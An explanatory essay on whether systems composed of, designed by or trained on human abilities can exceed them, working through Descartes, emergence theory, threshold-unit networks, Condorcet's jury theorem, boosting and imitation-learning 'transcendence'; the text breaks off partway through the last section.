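# Whether a system built from a species' capacities can exceed them: emergence and ceilings on capability

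## The claim that a system cannot exceed what it is built from

A ceiling claim is a claim that a system's capacities cannot exceed those of its components. A component is any part, member or source whose abilities go into a system, such as a neuron in a brain, a person on a committee, an ancestor's mental skill or a body of recorded human work. A capacity is what something can do reliably under stated conditions of time, tools and information, so having done it once is not enough. People make ceiling claims about groups, living things and machines. The most common version today is that whatever people compose, design or train out of human abilities cannot exceed the human level.

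Everyday experience supports the claim. As the technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, most things that people make lack their makers' powers: puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce. From cases like these, people come to think that a creator can pass on only some of its abilities, so a creation that outdid its creator would have to get the extra ability from nowhere. Voicing this doubt about machines smarter than people, Kelly asks, "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?" Some systems do have ceilings of this kind. A chain holds no more than its weakest link can, and a convoy that stays together sails no faster than its slowest ship.

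The picture of pouring is misleading in at least one respect, because passing on an ability doesn't use it up. A teacher who passes on long division can still do it afterwards. Kelly also lists exceptions that nobody finds uncanny, such as sons who outdid their fathers and pocket calculators that beat every schoolchild at arithmetic. A defender of the claim can answer that arithmetic is a narrow skill, or that a calculator gets its speed from its circuits rather than its designers. The second answer weakens the claim considerably, because it means that a system's ability can come from something other than its makers' abilities.

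### Composed of, made by, derived from

"Built from" conflates three relations. A committee is *composed of* its members and a brain of its neurons, and these components are inside the system and do its work. A machine is *made by* its designers, who are outside it, and it can keep running after they die. A descendant species is *derived from* its ancestors, and a model that learned from records of human work is derived from the people who left the records. In derivation, the new system receives a copy or trace of its sources, but the sources themselves are neither its parts nor its designers.

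One system can stand in all three relations, each to something different. A language model (a program that learns to predict text) is composed of billions of stored numbers, made by a few hundred engineers, and derived from the writing of millions of people. The claim that it cannot exceed what it is built from is plainly false of the numbers, since none of them can write a sentence. The claim is also false of the engineers if the model can translate a language that none of them speaks. The serious dispute is over whether the model can exceed the people whose writing it learned from.

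Derivation differs from the other two relations in that records can hold more than the recorder understood. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. Brahe spent the late 1500s recording the planets' positions in the sky, and Johannes Kepler later used the data to find that planets move in ellipses, which Brahe never discovered. Suppose a model were trained to predict each entry in Brahe's journal before he made it. Training strengthens whatever inside the model lowers its error, so it would strengthen any part able to work out when Mars will appear to reverse course. The best way for the model to predict Brahe's entries would be to know something about the planets that he did not.

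That argument is about what training rewards, and it leaves open whether a given model would find the law. *If Anyone Builds It* itself cites studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A later note on the same page reports AI systems doing new mathematical work and outperforming human mathematicians in some ways. The thought experiment still shows that a record can teach more than its author knew.

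### Exceeding whom?

The word "exceed" is as loose as "built from". Suppose three people sit an exam with three papers, each marked out of ten. A fourth, Dara, learned everything she knows about the exam subjects from the other three.

| | History | Chemistry | Law | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 9 | 4 | 5 | 18 |
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Dara | 8 | 7 | 7 | 22 |

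There are four levels that Dara might exceed:

- The average member among her teachers scores 17.
- The best member, meaning the single most capable component on the whole task, is Ana with 18.
- The best-of-each level comes from using, for every paper, whichever teacher is best at it: 9 + 9 + 8 = 26.
- The community level is what all the members achieve together, with their tools, records and time. Say that Ana, Ben and Chloe get a week and a library, settle by argument some questions that none of them could answer alone, and score 29.

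Dara passes the average member and the best member. She falls short of the best-of-each level and of the community level.

Dara never scores higher on any paper than the teacher who taught her that subject. This ceiling holds on every sub-task but not on the whole task, because no one teacher is good at every subject. If the examiners require at least 6 on each paper, Dara passes the exam and all three of her teachers fail it.

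Arithmetic fixes the order of three of the levels. Let s(i, j) be the score of member i on sub-task j. A member's total is the sum of s(i, j) over all j, and the best member's total is the largest of these. The best-of-each level adds up the largest s(i, j) for each j, so it can never be lower than the best member's total, which can never be lower than the average. The community level has no fixed place in this order. A group that quarrels can do worse than its best member, and a group with a good library and a year to spare can score far above 26. The community also works under different conditions from Dara, who had an afternoon and no books. Since a capacity always depends on stated conditions, comparing her 22 with their 29 mixes a difference in ability with a difference in time and tools.

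Many arguments about the "human level" switch between these readings. A machine that beats the world chess champion has surpassed the best individual player, but that is little evidence that it could match what all chess players have worked out and recorded over centuries. People make the opposite mistake when they take a machine's failure to match the whole of science as evidence that it cannot surpass even one scientist.

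### Descartes' causal principle

René Descartes gave the claim its classic philosophical form in 1641, in the third part of *Meditations on First Philosophy* (available in modern English from Early Modern Texts). He set out to prove that God exists, starting from the fact that he had an idea of God. His proof relied on the rule that the total cause of a thing must contain at least as much reality as the thing itself. He argued that an effect could get its reality only from its cause. It followed, he said, that something cannot arise from nothing and that the more perfect cannot arise from the less perfect. His idea of an infinite and supremely intelligent being represented more reality than he found in himself, so he concluded that such a being must exist and must have caused the idea.

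Taken strictly, the rule concerns degrees of reality, not ability. Thomas Hobbes objected that he could not see how one thing could be more real than another. Descartes replied that an infinite substance, God, has more reality than a finite substance, such as a mind or a body, and that a finite substance has more than a mode, which is a state or property of a substance, such as its shape. A dunce's mind and a genius's mind are both finite substances, so they rank equally. The rule limits ability only if one adds the premise that each capacity is part of a thing's reality or perfection, and that a greater capacity is a greater part.

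Descartes sometimes used that premise. He counted intelligence and power among God's perfections, and he argued that because he was a thinking thing, his cause must also be a thinking thing. He ruled out his parents as that cause because they had only brought about an arrangement of matter.

Descartes dropped this claim under pressure. Early Modern Texts also publishes his contemporaries' objections, including a set written mainly by the friar and scholar Marin Mersenne. As a counterexample, Mersenne wrote that flies and plants come from sun, rain and earth, which have no life, even though life is nobler than anything merely bodily. Descartes answered that animals lack reason, so any perfection they have is also present in lifeless bodies. But a fly can see and steer, which mud cannot do. If these abilities don't make the fly more perfect than mud, then his principle allows new capacities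 to arise from matter that has none of them, and it sets no ceiling on ability, except perhaps on reason.

Descartes's fallback was that if flies did have some extra perfection, sun, rain and earth could not be their whole cause, and something else must have supplied it. This protects the principle from every possible counterexample, but it also means that no observation supports it. Mersenne's biology was wrong, since flies hatch from eggs, but his objection does not depend on flies. The human-origins argument, discussed in a later section, replaces sun, rain and earth with ape-like ancestors.

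The word "contain" is also ambiguous. Descartes allowed a cause to contain its effect either straightforwardly or "in some higher form", so that God, who is not hot, can still produce heat. If containing a property in a higher form only means being able to produce it, then every cause contains its effects by definition, and the principle doesn't rule out a dull cause producing a brilliant effect. If the cause must have the property straightforwardly, then the principle wrongly implies that cold flint and cold steel can't strike a hot spark. The principle seems compelling mainly when a reader switches between these two meanings without noticing.

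He compared ideas to pictures, which can fall short of the things they are taken from but cannot surpass them. People who doubt that a model can outdo the human work it learned from make much the same claim. He also considered whether several partial causes might each have given him one of the perfections in his idea of God. He rejected this because, he argued, God's perfections form an indivisible unity. That reason applies only to God, so it is no objection to Dara's taking history from Ana and chemistry from Ben. Three centuries later, the mathematician John von Neumann described the same intuition about machines that build other machines, a case covered in a separate section below.

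### The fallacy of composition

A version of the claim about parts is far older than Descartes's version about causes, and Aristotle rejected it in the *Rhetoric*. He gives "one good thing cannot be made up of two bad things" as an example of a fallacious line of argument. He also cites a play about Orestes, who killed his mother because she had killed his father. It is right that a woman who kills her husband should die, and right that a son should avenge his father, but the two together may not make a right act.

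Logicians now call this kind of mistake the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that a property of the parts must also belong to the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of inferring "this is an excellent team" from "every member of this team is an excellent researcher", which fails if the members cannot work together. *The fallacies of composition and division in Aristotle* explains that medieval logicians, following Aristotle, used the same name for a different fallacy.

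Some inferences from parts to whole are valid. If all the peas in a tin are green, the tinful is green. *The fallacies of composition and division*, by van Eemeren and Grootendorst, gives two conditions a property must meet for such an inference to hold. The property must be absolute, meaning that one can tell whether a thing has it without comparing it to others of its kind, and it must not depend on how the parts fit together. "Green" meets both conditions. "Light" fails the first, because an agricultural machine made entirely of light parts is still not a light machine. "Poisonous" fails the second, because sodium and chlorine are both poisonous but together make table salt. "World-class" fails both when applied to football players and then to their team.

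Ability, like being "world-class", is a matter of comparison, and a whole's ability usually depends on how its parts work together. So "no member can do this" does not by itself imply "the group cannot do this". Fallacy Files gives an example of the same form, using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term "expansive" for properties, such as visibility, that pass from all the parts to the whole. Invisibility is not expansive, since every visible object consists of atoms too small to see. Inability, like invisibility, is a lack, and a whole need not share a lack that all its parts have.

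This shows only that the inference is invalid, and its conclusion may still be true. Rejecting every ceiling because people argue badly for ceilings would also be a fallacy. A convoy, for example, really is as slow as its slowest ship. The stock examples, such as excellent researchers who make a poor team, show that a whole can be worse than its parts, so they are not evidence that a whole can be better. Showing that requires an actual example and an explanation of how the whole exceeds its parts. The fallacy also concerns only parts, so it has no direct bearing on a machine's designers or a species' ancestors, who are not parts of what came from them.

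### The ceiling claim as an argument

Now that we have separated the relations and the levels, we can set out the reasoning behind the claim in six lines. This version is about the best member.

1. A system has no source of capacity other than its components.
2. A component can contribute only capacities that it already has, at no higher level than it has them.
3. The contributions of several components never amount to more than the best member could do alone.
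4. So no system exceeds its best member.
5. Some systems have only human abilities among their components.
6. So those systems cannot exceed the most capable human.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but Dara is a counterexample to line 3 because she got everything from her teachers, none of it at a higher level than theirs, and outscored the best of them. A defender can respond by replacing "best member" with "best-of-each level" or "community level", but each change weakens the claim and makes it harder to refute.

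Line 1 is false if the way components are connected adds capacities, or if a system can gain capacities by trying things and keeping what works. Line 2 is false if a maker can put into a machine, or a recorder into a journal, something they cannot do themselves. Biological evolution and accumulated culture are evidence on line 4, since both have long records of what developed from what. Line 5 is more questionable than it looks, because a machine that people designed also runs on circuits, and the speed of a circuit was never a human ability.

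## How connected parts gain capacities that none has alone

Neither hydrochloric acid nor nitric acid dissolves gold alone, but a mixture of the two does. The English philosopher George Henry Lewes, in *Resultants and Emergents* (1875), gave this as an example of what he called emergents, effects that nobody could have foreseen from the ingredients. A composed system can therefore exceed its components.

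The philosophers who first wrote about emergence collected many cases of connected parts gaining capacities that no part has alone, but explained almost none of these cases. A network of three simple switches is a small enough case to explain completely.

### Sums and emergents

John Stuart Mill described the idea before Lewes named it. His chapter *Of the Composition of Causes*, first published in 1843, distinguishes two ways causes act together. In mechanics, the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up as far north and as far east as each force alone would have carried it. In chemistry, Mill thought, the separate laws often stop applying and new ones replace them. Water, for example, shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Mill called these new laws heteropathic, meaning that they are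 not compounded from the separate laws.

Mill applied this to living things too. He argued that no knowledge of gelatine, fibrin and the other substances in a tongue could let anyone predict that it can taste, because a conclusion cannot contain an elementary fact that was missing from the premises. This sounds like Descartes's causal principle moved into logic, but while Descartes inferred that a cause must already contain whatever is in its effect, Mill inferred that combining things brings new laws into play. He also hoped that chemists would one day find general laws linking compounds to their elements, which would make chemistry a deductive science.

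Lewes contrasted emergents with resultants, which are sums or differences of the forces that produce them. He too expected the boundary between the two to move. Some day, he wrote, a mathematical formula might express the unseen process by which gases become water, and until then "we must regard the water as an emergent." So Lewes applied the label partly because of what chemists did not yet know. Chemists now know how nitric and hydrochloric acid together dissolve gold. Nitric acid can pull electrons off gold atoms, but on its own it stalls almost at once. Chloride from the hydrochloric acid binds the few gold ions that form, which would otherwise stop the reaction. The mixture can therefore dissolve gold even though neither acid gains a new power.

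The philosopher William Wimsatt approached the subject from the other side, by asking when a property of a whole is merely a sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* lists the conditions that he set out in 1994, and the weight of a bag of coins meets all of them:

- **Intersubstitution:** swapping one coin's place with another's leaves the weight the same.
- **Commutativity and associativity:** the order in which the coins go in, and how someone groups them along the way, make no difference.
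- **Decomposition and reaggregation:** dividing the coins into piles and putting them back together leaves the weight the same.
- **Linearity:** each coin adds its own weight, and no coin makes another heavier or lighter.

A clock's ability to keep time fails these tests. If someone swaps a spring with a wheel, or takes the clock apart and pours the pieces back into the case, the clock no longer tells the time. On this approach, a property is emergent if it fails one or more of the tests, which makes emergence very common. Emergence can also make a system worse, since parts that interact can interfere with each other.

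### Novelty without a mechanism

In the 1920s emergence grew into a theory of the whole history of nature. In *Emergence*, a lecture he gave in 1922, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan argued that evolution occasionally produces something genuinely new. His examples included new kinds of atom and molecule, life, mind and reflective thought. Each involved a new kind of relation among existing things, which someone who knew only the earlier levels could not have predicted. He called the doctrine "a continued protest against mechanical interpretation", but he also rejected any vital force or divine intervention at particular steps. He declined to explain the steps, agreeing with the philosopher Samuel Alexander that we must accept them "with natural piety".

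Critics have fairly complained ever since that emergent evolution names novelty without giving a mechanism for it. Morgan was right to look for the novelty in relations among the parts, but he had no way to tell which relations would produce which capacities. His theory is therefore compatible with any outcome, including one in which apes never gave rise to people.

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) stated the idea most carefully in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*. He called a whole's characteristic properties emergent if nobody could deduce them, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how its parts behave alone or in wholes with other arrangements. His most plausible example was silver chloride. As far as anyone then knew, the only way to learn its properties was to study samples of it, and studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds would not help. He did not claim that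 the example was conclusive.

Broad also held that explaining a whole requires knowing both how its parts behave separately and the law by which those behaviours combine. That law can never be worked out from the parts' separate behaviour alone, even in a case as simple as two taps filling a tank. If both taps draw on the same pipe, they will probably deliver less water per minute together than the sum of what each delivers alone. People overlook the need for a law of combination because in mechanics they already know it well.

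By this standard a clock is not emergent. Someone who had never seen one could predict exactly what it would do from mechanics and a description of how its springs and wheels fit together. Yet the clock keeps time, which no spring or wheel in it does alone. A composed system can therefore exceed its components without being emergent in Broad's sense, so rejecting emergence is not a reason to believe in ceilings on capability.

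Broad mocked the view that some differences in behaviour do not depend on structure at all, which he said meant swallowing unexplained differences whole with the "philosophic jam" of natural piety. His own emergent laws are similarly unexplained, though, because he described the law for silver chloride as unique and ultimate, meaning that nothing further explains it. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* raises another doubt about him. Broad argued that emergence is logically possible, but a theory can avoid contradicting itself and still describe something that could never exist.

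The movement lost popularity mostly because of progress in science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between neighbouring levels of nature. Chemists began to find the laws of combination that Broad had thought might not exist.

### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers now distinguish two kinds of emergence that the older writers treated as one. In both, a whole has a capacity that its parts lack. The capacity follows from the parts and their arrangement in weak emergence, but not in strong emergence, even in principle. Similarly, the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced even in principle from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent when those truths are merely unexpected given the principles at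 that level. His version of weak emergence depends on the observer, since an expert may expect what surprises a beginner.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, set a stricter test meant to avoid this. He called a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the conditions outside the system, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. He illustrated this with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live, and a live cell survives only if two or three are.

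That rule produces patterns such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps, although no individual cell moves and nothing in the rule specifies movement. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, keeps changing and scatters smaller patterns across the grid. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows forever except to run it. Running it shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps, apart from a few gliders that keep travelling outwards. Conway proved that gliders and a few other patterns can act as the parts of a general-purpose computer.

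*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some critics of Bedau's definition, including Wilson, have objected that needing a simulation is a fact about what people can know, not about the system. Bedau had anticipated this objection, arguing that even a calculator with unlimited powers would have to go through the steps, though far faster than we could. The dispute matters for the metaphysics of emergence but matters little for ceilings on capability, because what a system can do doesn't depend on whether its behavior can be worked out without a simulation.

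Strong emergence is much more controversial. In the version Bedau discussed, the whole has causal powers over its parts that do not arise from the parts' combined powers. He granted that this is logically possible but found it "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its defenders kept citing the same papers, most of them about 25 years old, by the scientists Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry. Chalmers thinks there is one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. The ceiling claim fails for composed systems whichever of them is right, because weak emergence is enough to refute it.

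Even when emergence is weak, the behaviour of a whole can still be hard to work out. This was a theme of the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different". *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) marked the essay's anniversary with eight scientists' descriptions of emergent phenomena in their own fields. Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Physicists knew all the laws needed to explain superconductivity, in which some materials carry current without resistance, about thirty years before anyone explained it.

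Anderson also showed how size alone can produce a new property. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid that turns inside out some 30 billion times a second, so it does not point one way for long. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is so unlikely to turn inside out that it never does. It stays left-handed or right-handed, even though the laws that govern its atoms favour neither form.

### A task that one unit cannot do and three can

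A threshold unit is a simplified neuron with several inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). Each input has a weight, a fixed number that is positive if the input pushes the unit towards firing and negative if it pushes the other way. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on and fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold.

Now take the task of firing when exactly one of two inputs is on. Many staircases have a light that works like this, with a switch at the top and another at the bottom, so that flipping either one always changes the light. Logicians call the function "exclusive or". No threshold unit can compute it, whatever its weights and threshold. To see why, call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ, and write down what each case requires:

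- Both inputs are off. The total is 0 and the unit must not fire, so θ > 0.
- Only the first input is on. The unit must fire, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Only the second input is on. The unit must fire, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Both inputs are on. The unit must not fire, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no such unit exists. Each input has to be strong enough to fire the unit alone, so the unit also fires when both are on, even though it should stay off. One unit can get at most three of the four cases right, for example by firing whenever at least one input is on.

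Three units can do the whole task. They can be the kind von Neumann used to describe formal models of the nervous system in his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Each unit has a threshold of 1 or 2 and fires if at least that many of its excitatory inputs are on, unless any inhibitory input is on. The proof above also covers these units, because an inhibitory input acts like one with a very large negative weight.

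Units A, B and C each have a threshold of 1. The first input excites A and inhibits B, and the second excites B and inhibits A. Both A and B excite C, whose output is the answer.

| First input | Second input | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fires when the first input is on and the second is off, B fires when the second is on and the first is off, and C fires if either A or B has fired. Each unit takes a moment to respond, so the answer comes two moments after the inputs. C receives only the outputs of A and B, which have already converted the original inputs into a form it can use. This lets C compute a function of those inputs that no single unit can compute alone.

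This meets Broad's requirements in full. We know what each unit does alone, and the rule for combining them is that one unit's output becomes another's input. Anyone can derive the last column of the table from those two facts, without having to accept anything with natural piety.

### How far networks of units can go

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proved that networks like this one can carry out any behaviour that someone can define, in von Neumann's words, "logically, strictly, and unambiguously in a finite number of words". Behaviour here means which input signals lead to which output signals. People had often claimed that the nervous system does things too complicated for any mechanism, and some had tried to name examples. Von Neumann thought that the result put an end to such arguments, because anyone who described an example completely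 would show that a network could do it.

For tasks that depend only on which inputs are on at a given moment, the construction extends the three-unit network. Each case in the full table for which the output should be on gets its own detector, made of a few units, just as A and B each detected one case. All the detectors connect to a final unit that fires if any of them does. Detecting the case in which every input is off requires a unit that fires all the time. A unit that excites itself will do this once something has started it.

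Von Neumann's wording slightly overstates the result. A finite network has only finitely many states, so it cannot check whether the brackets match in texts of arbitrary length, although that task is easy to describe. The result holds when the input size is bounded. It does not remove the limits that apply to all computation, which a later section covers.

One of von Neumann's two reservations was about size. A network may exist in principle and still be too big to fit inside the organism. With 20 inputs, the table of cases has 1,048,576 rows, and with 300 it has more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many tasks have much shorter solutions. For example, a single unit can detect whether at least one of 20 inputs is on, while the table method would use 1,048,575 detectors. But the result doesn't guarantee that a given task has a short solution.

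His other reservation was about description. It is easy to say how a machine might recognise a triangle with straight sides. One can then add triangles with curved sides, triangles with gaps in their outlines, and triangles that consist only of shading, and the list keeps growing and gets vague at the edges. Recognising triangles is itself only a tiny part of seeing that one thing looks like another. Von Neumann suspected that nobody could write down a complete definition of visual likeness in any practical amount of space, and that the simplest description of it might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. For behaviour like that, the result gives no help to a designer who wants to start from a description. (A network that improves by trial can do without one, as a later section explains.)

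He also acknowledged that his units oversimplify real neurons. Because the proof is about formal units, it shows what connecting simple parts can achieve but not how any brain works.

### What this means for ceilings on composed systems

The fallacy of composition shows only that the inference from parts to whole is invalid, not that any system actually exceeds its best member. The three-unit network does, since it gets all four cases right and its best member gets only three. This one counterexample refutes the claim that no composed system exceeds its best member.

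If the wiring counts as a component, the network has not exceeded its components, but the ceiling claim then means only that a system cannot do more than its parts can do when arranged in that way. Nobody would dispute that, and it sets no limit on anything. A defender of the claim could also reply that whoever designed the wiring supplied the missing ability. That may be true here, but it concedes that the network can do more than its parts and changes the question to whether a system can exceed its makers.

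The best-of-each level is easier to defend as a ceiling. In each of the four cases, at least one unit gives the right answer, so the network only matches that level. But recognising which case has come up and using the right unit's answer takes more units and more wiring, so the original units can't reach even this level until they are connected.

Still, a given arrangement may not work, and people may fail to find a good one. If unit C and the thresholds stay as they are, and each of the four connections from the inputs to A and B can be excitatory, inhibitory or absent, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible networks. Only two compute "exactly one", and they are the same network with A and B swapped. Removing one inhibitory connection leaves a network that fires whenever at least one input is on, which a single unit could do alone. With 100 such connections, there would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ networks to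 search.

A good arrangement also has to tolerate faults in its parts. Von Neumann noted that a long computation might take a billion steps, and he estimated that an error in any one of nearly 30 per cent of them could ruin the whole result. Even if each step went wrong only once in a billion times, about one run in four would contain such an error.

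## How pooling imperfect performers can beat the best of them

The simplest protection against faulty parts is to give several of them the same job and go with the majority. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet calculated how well this works for people. He considered voters answering a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each voter is right with the same probability, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't change the chance of another's.

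If three judges are each independently right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two can be right in three ways, depending on who is wrong, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, for a total of 0.432. The majority is right in either case, so it is right 64.8% of the time.

If each of three judges is right with probability p, the same sum gives the majority a 3p² − 2p³ chance of being right. The gain over a single judge is p(1 − p)(2p − 1), which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Condorcet's theorem extends this to any odd number of judges. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 1 if p is above one half and falls towards 0 if it is below.

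| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the middle column, the majority outperforms the best member. It also exceeds the best-of-each level, because no judge has more than a 60% chance of being right on any question. At least one of three judges is right 93.6% of the time, but the group can't rely on this because nobody can tell at the time which judge is right.

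A majority vote is more likely to beat the best judge when all the judges are equally accurate. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 74.4% of the time, which is better than the average judge but worse than the best one. The two weaker judges change the result only when they both disagree with the best one. Based on their accuracy alone, the odds that they are right are 0.36 to 0.16, or 2.25 to 1. Based on hers alone, the odds that she is right are 4 to 1, so the group would do better to ignore them. Their votes would improve on her judgment only if she were right less than about 69% of the time.

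A group can fix this by giving each vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is that member's accuracy. Four 60% judges then overrule the 80% judge only when they are unanimous, and the group is right 80.5% of the time, compared with 80% for the best judge alone. With the right weights, a group whose members err independently never does worse than its best member, but setting those weights requires knowing how reliable each member is.

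### When members share their mistakes

Independence matters even more than numbers. Suppose n people estimate the weight of an ox. Each person's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if nobody leans high or low), and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

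Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. If a typical individual error is 10 kg, the typical error of the average is as follows.

| People | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 kg | 10 kg | 10 kg |
| 5 | 4.5 kg | 6.0 kg | 7.7 kg |
| 100 | 1.0 kg | 4.6 kg | 7.1 kg |
| Unlimited | 0 kg | 4.5 kg | 7.1 kg |

If people's errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates can't do better than averaging 1/ρ independent ones, however large the crowd. At a correlation of 0.2, a million people can't do better than five people whose errors are independent. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If everyone tends to guess 3 kg too high, the average will too.

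Majority votes stop improving for the same reason. Suppose 101 judges all copy one source, which is right 60% of the time, on a random half of the questions and judge for themselves on the rest. The majority is then right 79% of the time, compared with 98% if they always judged for themselves, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 80%.

Language models are good subjects for testing this because researchers can copy a model exactly, but not a person. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) put three small models from different companies in a chat room and had them discuss a question until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of plastic disks in a photographed jar, their agreed answers had a squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of their first guesses. Discussion did not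 improve the estimates when the group consisted of three copies of a single model.

Yet Google's model on its own beat the mixed groups at counting disks and at forecasting the 2026 football World Cup, and Anthropic's beat them at judging conference papers. So these groups did better than their average member but worse than their best one, though nobody could have said beforehand which model would lead on which task.

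In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a pool of language models forecast better than its best member. Douven asked 15 models for probabilities on questions from a prediction market, including 94 whose answers became known only after every model's training data ended, and scored the forecasts by their average squared gap from the outcome, so lower is better. A plain average of the models scored 0.313. A weighted combination, fitted to 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241 and beat every individual model. The weighting mostly favored models whose errors were unlike the others', largely regardless of accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models got negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the pooled forecast.

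However, answering 50% to every question, which takes no knowledge, scores 0.25. All fifteen models did worse than that, and the best combination did only slightly better. Fitting the weights also required known outcomes, so the method did more than pool forecasts.

Pooling can also lower accuracy, as the 40% column of Condorcet's table predicts. *REALM* (2026) tests models trained on labels from crowd workers of uneven reliability. On a set of comments labelled for toxicity, where unreliable workers could outvote the others, training on the majority label gave 66.6% accuracy, compared with 70.8% for training on the unpooled labels. The paper's method estimates how reliable each worker is while it trains the model. On a related set, it reached 93.5% accuracy, even though half the workers agreed with the correct label barely more often than chance. Training on the correct labels gave 96.3%.

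### Boosting: choosing where the mistakes fall

Independent mistakes sometimes coincide by chance, so pooling works even better when mistakes never coincide, as the "exactly one" task from the previous section shows. A threshold unit can get three of the four cases right in several ways, each of which gets a different case wrong.

| Inputs | Right answer | Fires if either is on | Fires unless both are on | Fires if only the first is on | Majority |
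| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **0** | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors are in bold. Each unit is right 75% of the time, and the majority is always right. If three judges were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right only about 84% of the time.

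In 1990 the computer scientist Robert Schapire proved that a trainer can bring about this kind of arrangement on purpose. He started from a weak learner, a training method whose rules are only slightly better than guessing, and showed how to turn it into a strong one, whose error can be as small as anyone likes. This is now known as boosting. His construction has four steps:

1. Train a first rule on the ordinary mix of cases.
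2. Train a second rule on a new mix, chosen so that the first rule is right exactly half the time and its answers are no use as a guide.
3. Train a third rule only on cases where the first two disagree.
4. Answer with the majority of the three.

In the table, the first unit fails when both inputs are on, so the second mix gives that case half the total weight. The second unit gets that case right but fails when both inputs are off. The two units disagree only in those two cases, and the third unit gets both right.

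Schapire showed that if each of the three rules is wrong on at most a fraction α of the examples in its own mix, their majority vote is wrong on at most 3α² − 2α³ of the examples in the ordinary mix. This is Condorcet's formula applied to errors, but Schapire derived it without assuming independence. If α is 40%, the bound is 35.2%. The trio can serve as a single rule in a larger trio, which lowers the bound to 28.4%. After six rounds, with 3⁶ = 729 rules, it is about 0.24%.

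The proof requires the weak learner to beat guessing on *every* mix of cases, including mixes made up entirely of cases the earlier rules got wrong. Human experts aren't guaranteed to do this, because a very hard case may fool all of them in the same way. The trainer also needs many cases with known right answers.

Boosting requires that, for every mix of cases, some available rule beats guessing by a fixed margin. This requirement is stronger than it looks. For any finite set of cases, von Neumann's theorem on two-player games implies that if the requirement holds, some weighted vote of the rules is right on every case. That vote was therefore available from the pool all along, and boosting is a way to find it. Boosting easily beats the best single rule, but a majority of fixed rules can be right about a case only if at least one of them is, so boosting can never beat choosing the best rule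 for each case.

### Models that imitate many people

Pooling can also happen inside a single system built from many sources. Training a model on records of people's chess games pushes the probability it gives each possible next move towards how often people chose that move. Since the model learns only to imitate, it seems that it could at best equal its sources.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, made the question precise. There are k sources, and source i gives answer y to input x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A reward r(x, y) measures how good the answer is, and R(f) is the average reward that a source or model f earns over a set of test inputs. A trained model f̂ achieves transcendence if

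R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

In words, transcendence means passing the best member.

Their first result goes against the model. Assume that all the sources answer the same inputs equally often, and give the model unlimited data and the freedom to fit it perfectly. The best possible imitation is then the average of the sources:

f̂(y|x) = (1/k) × (f₁(y|x) + … + f_k(y|x))

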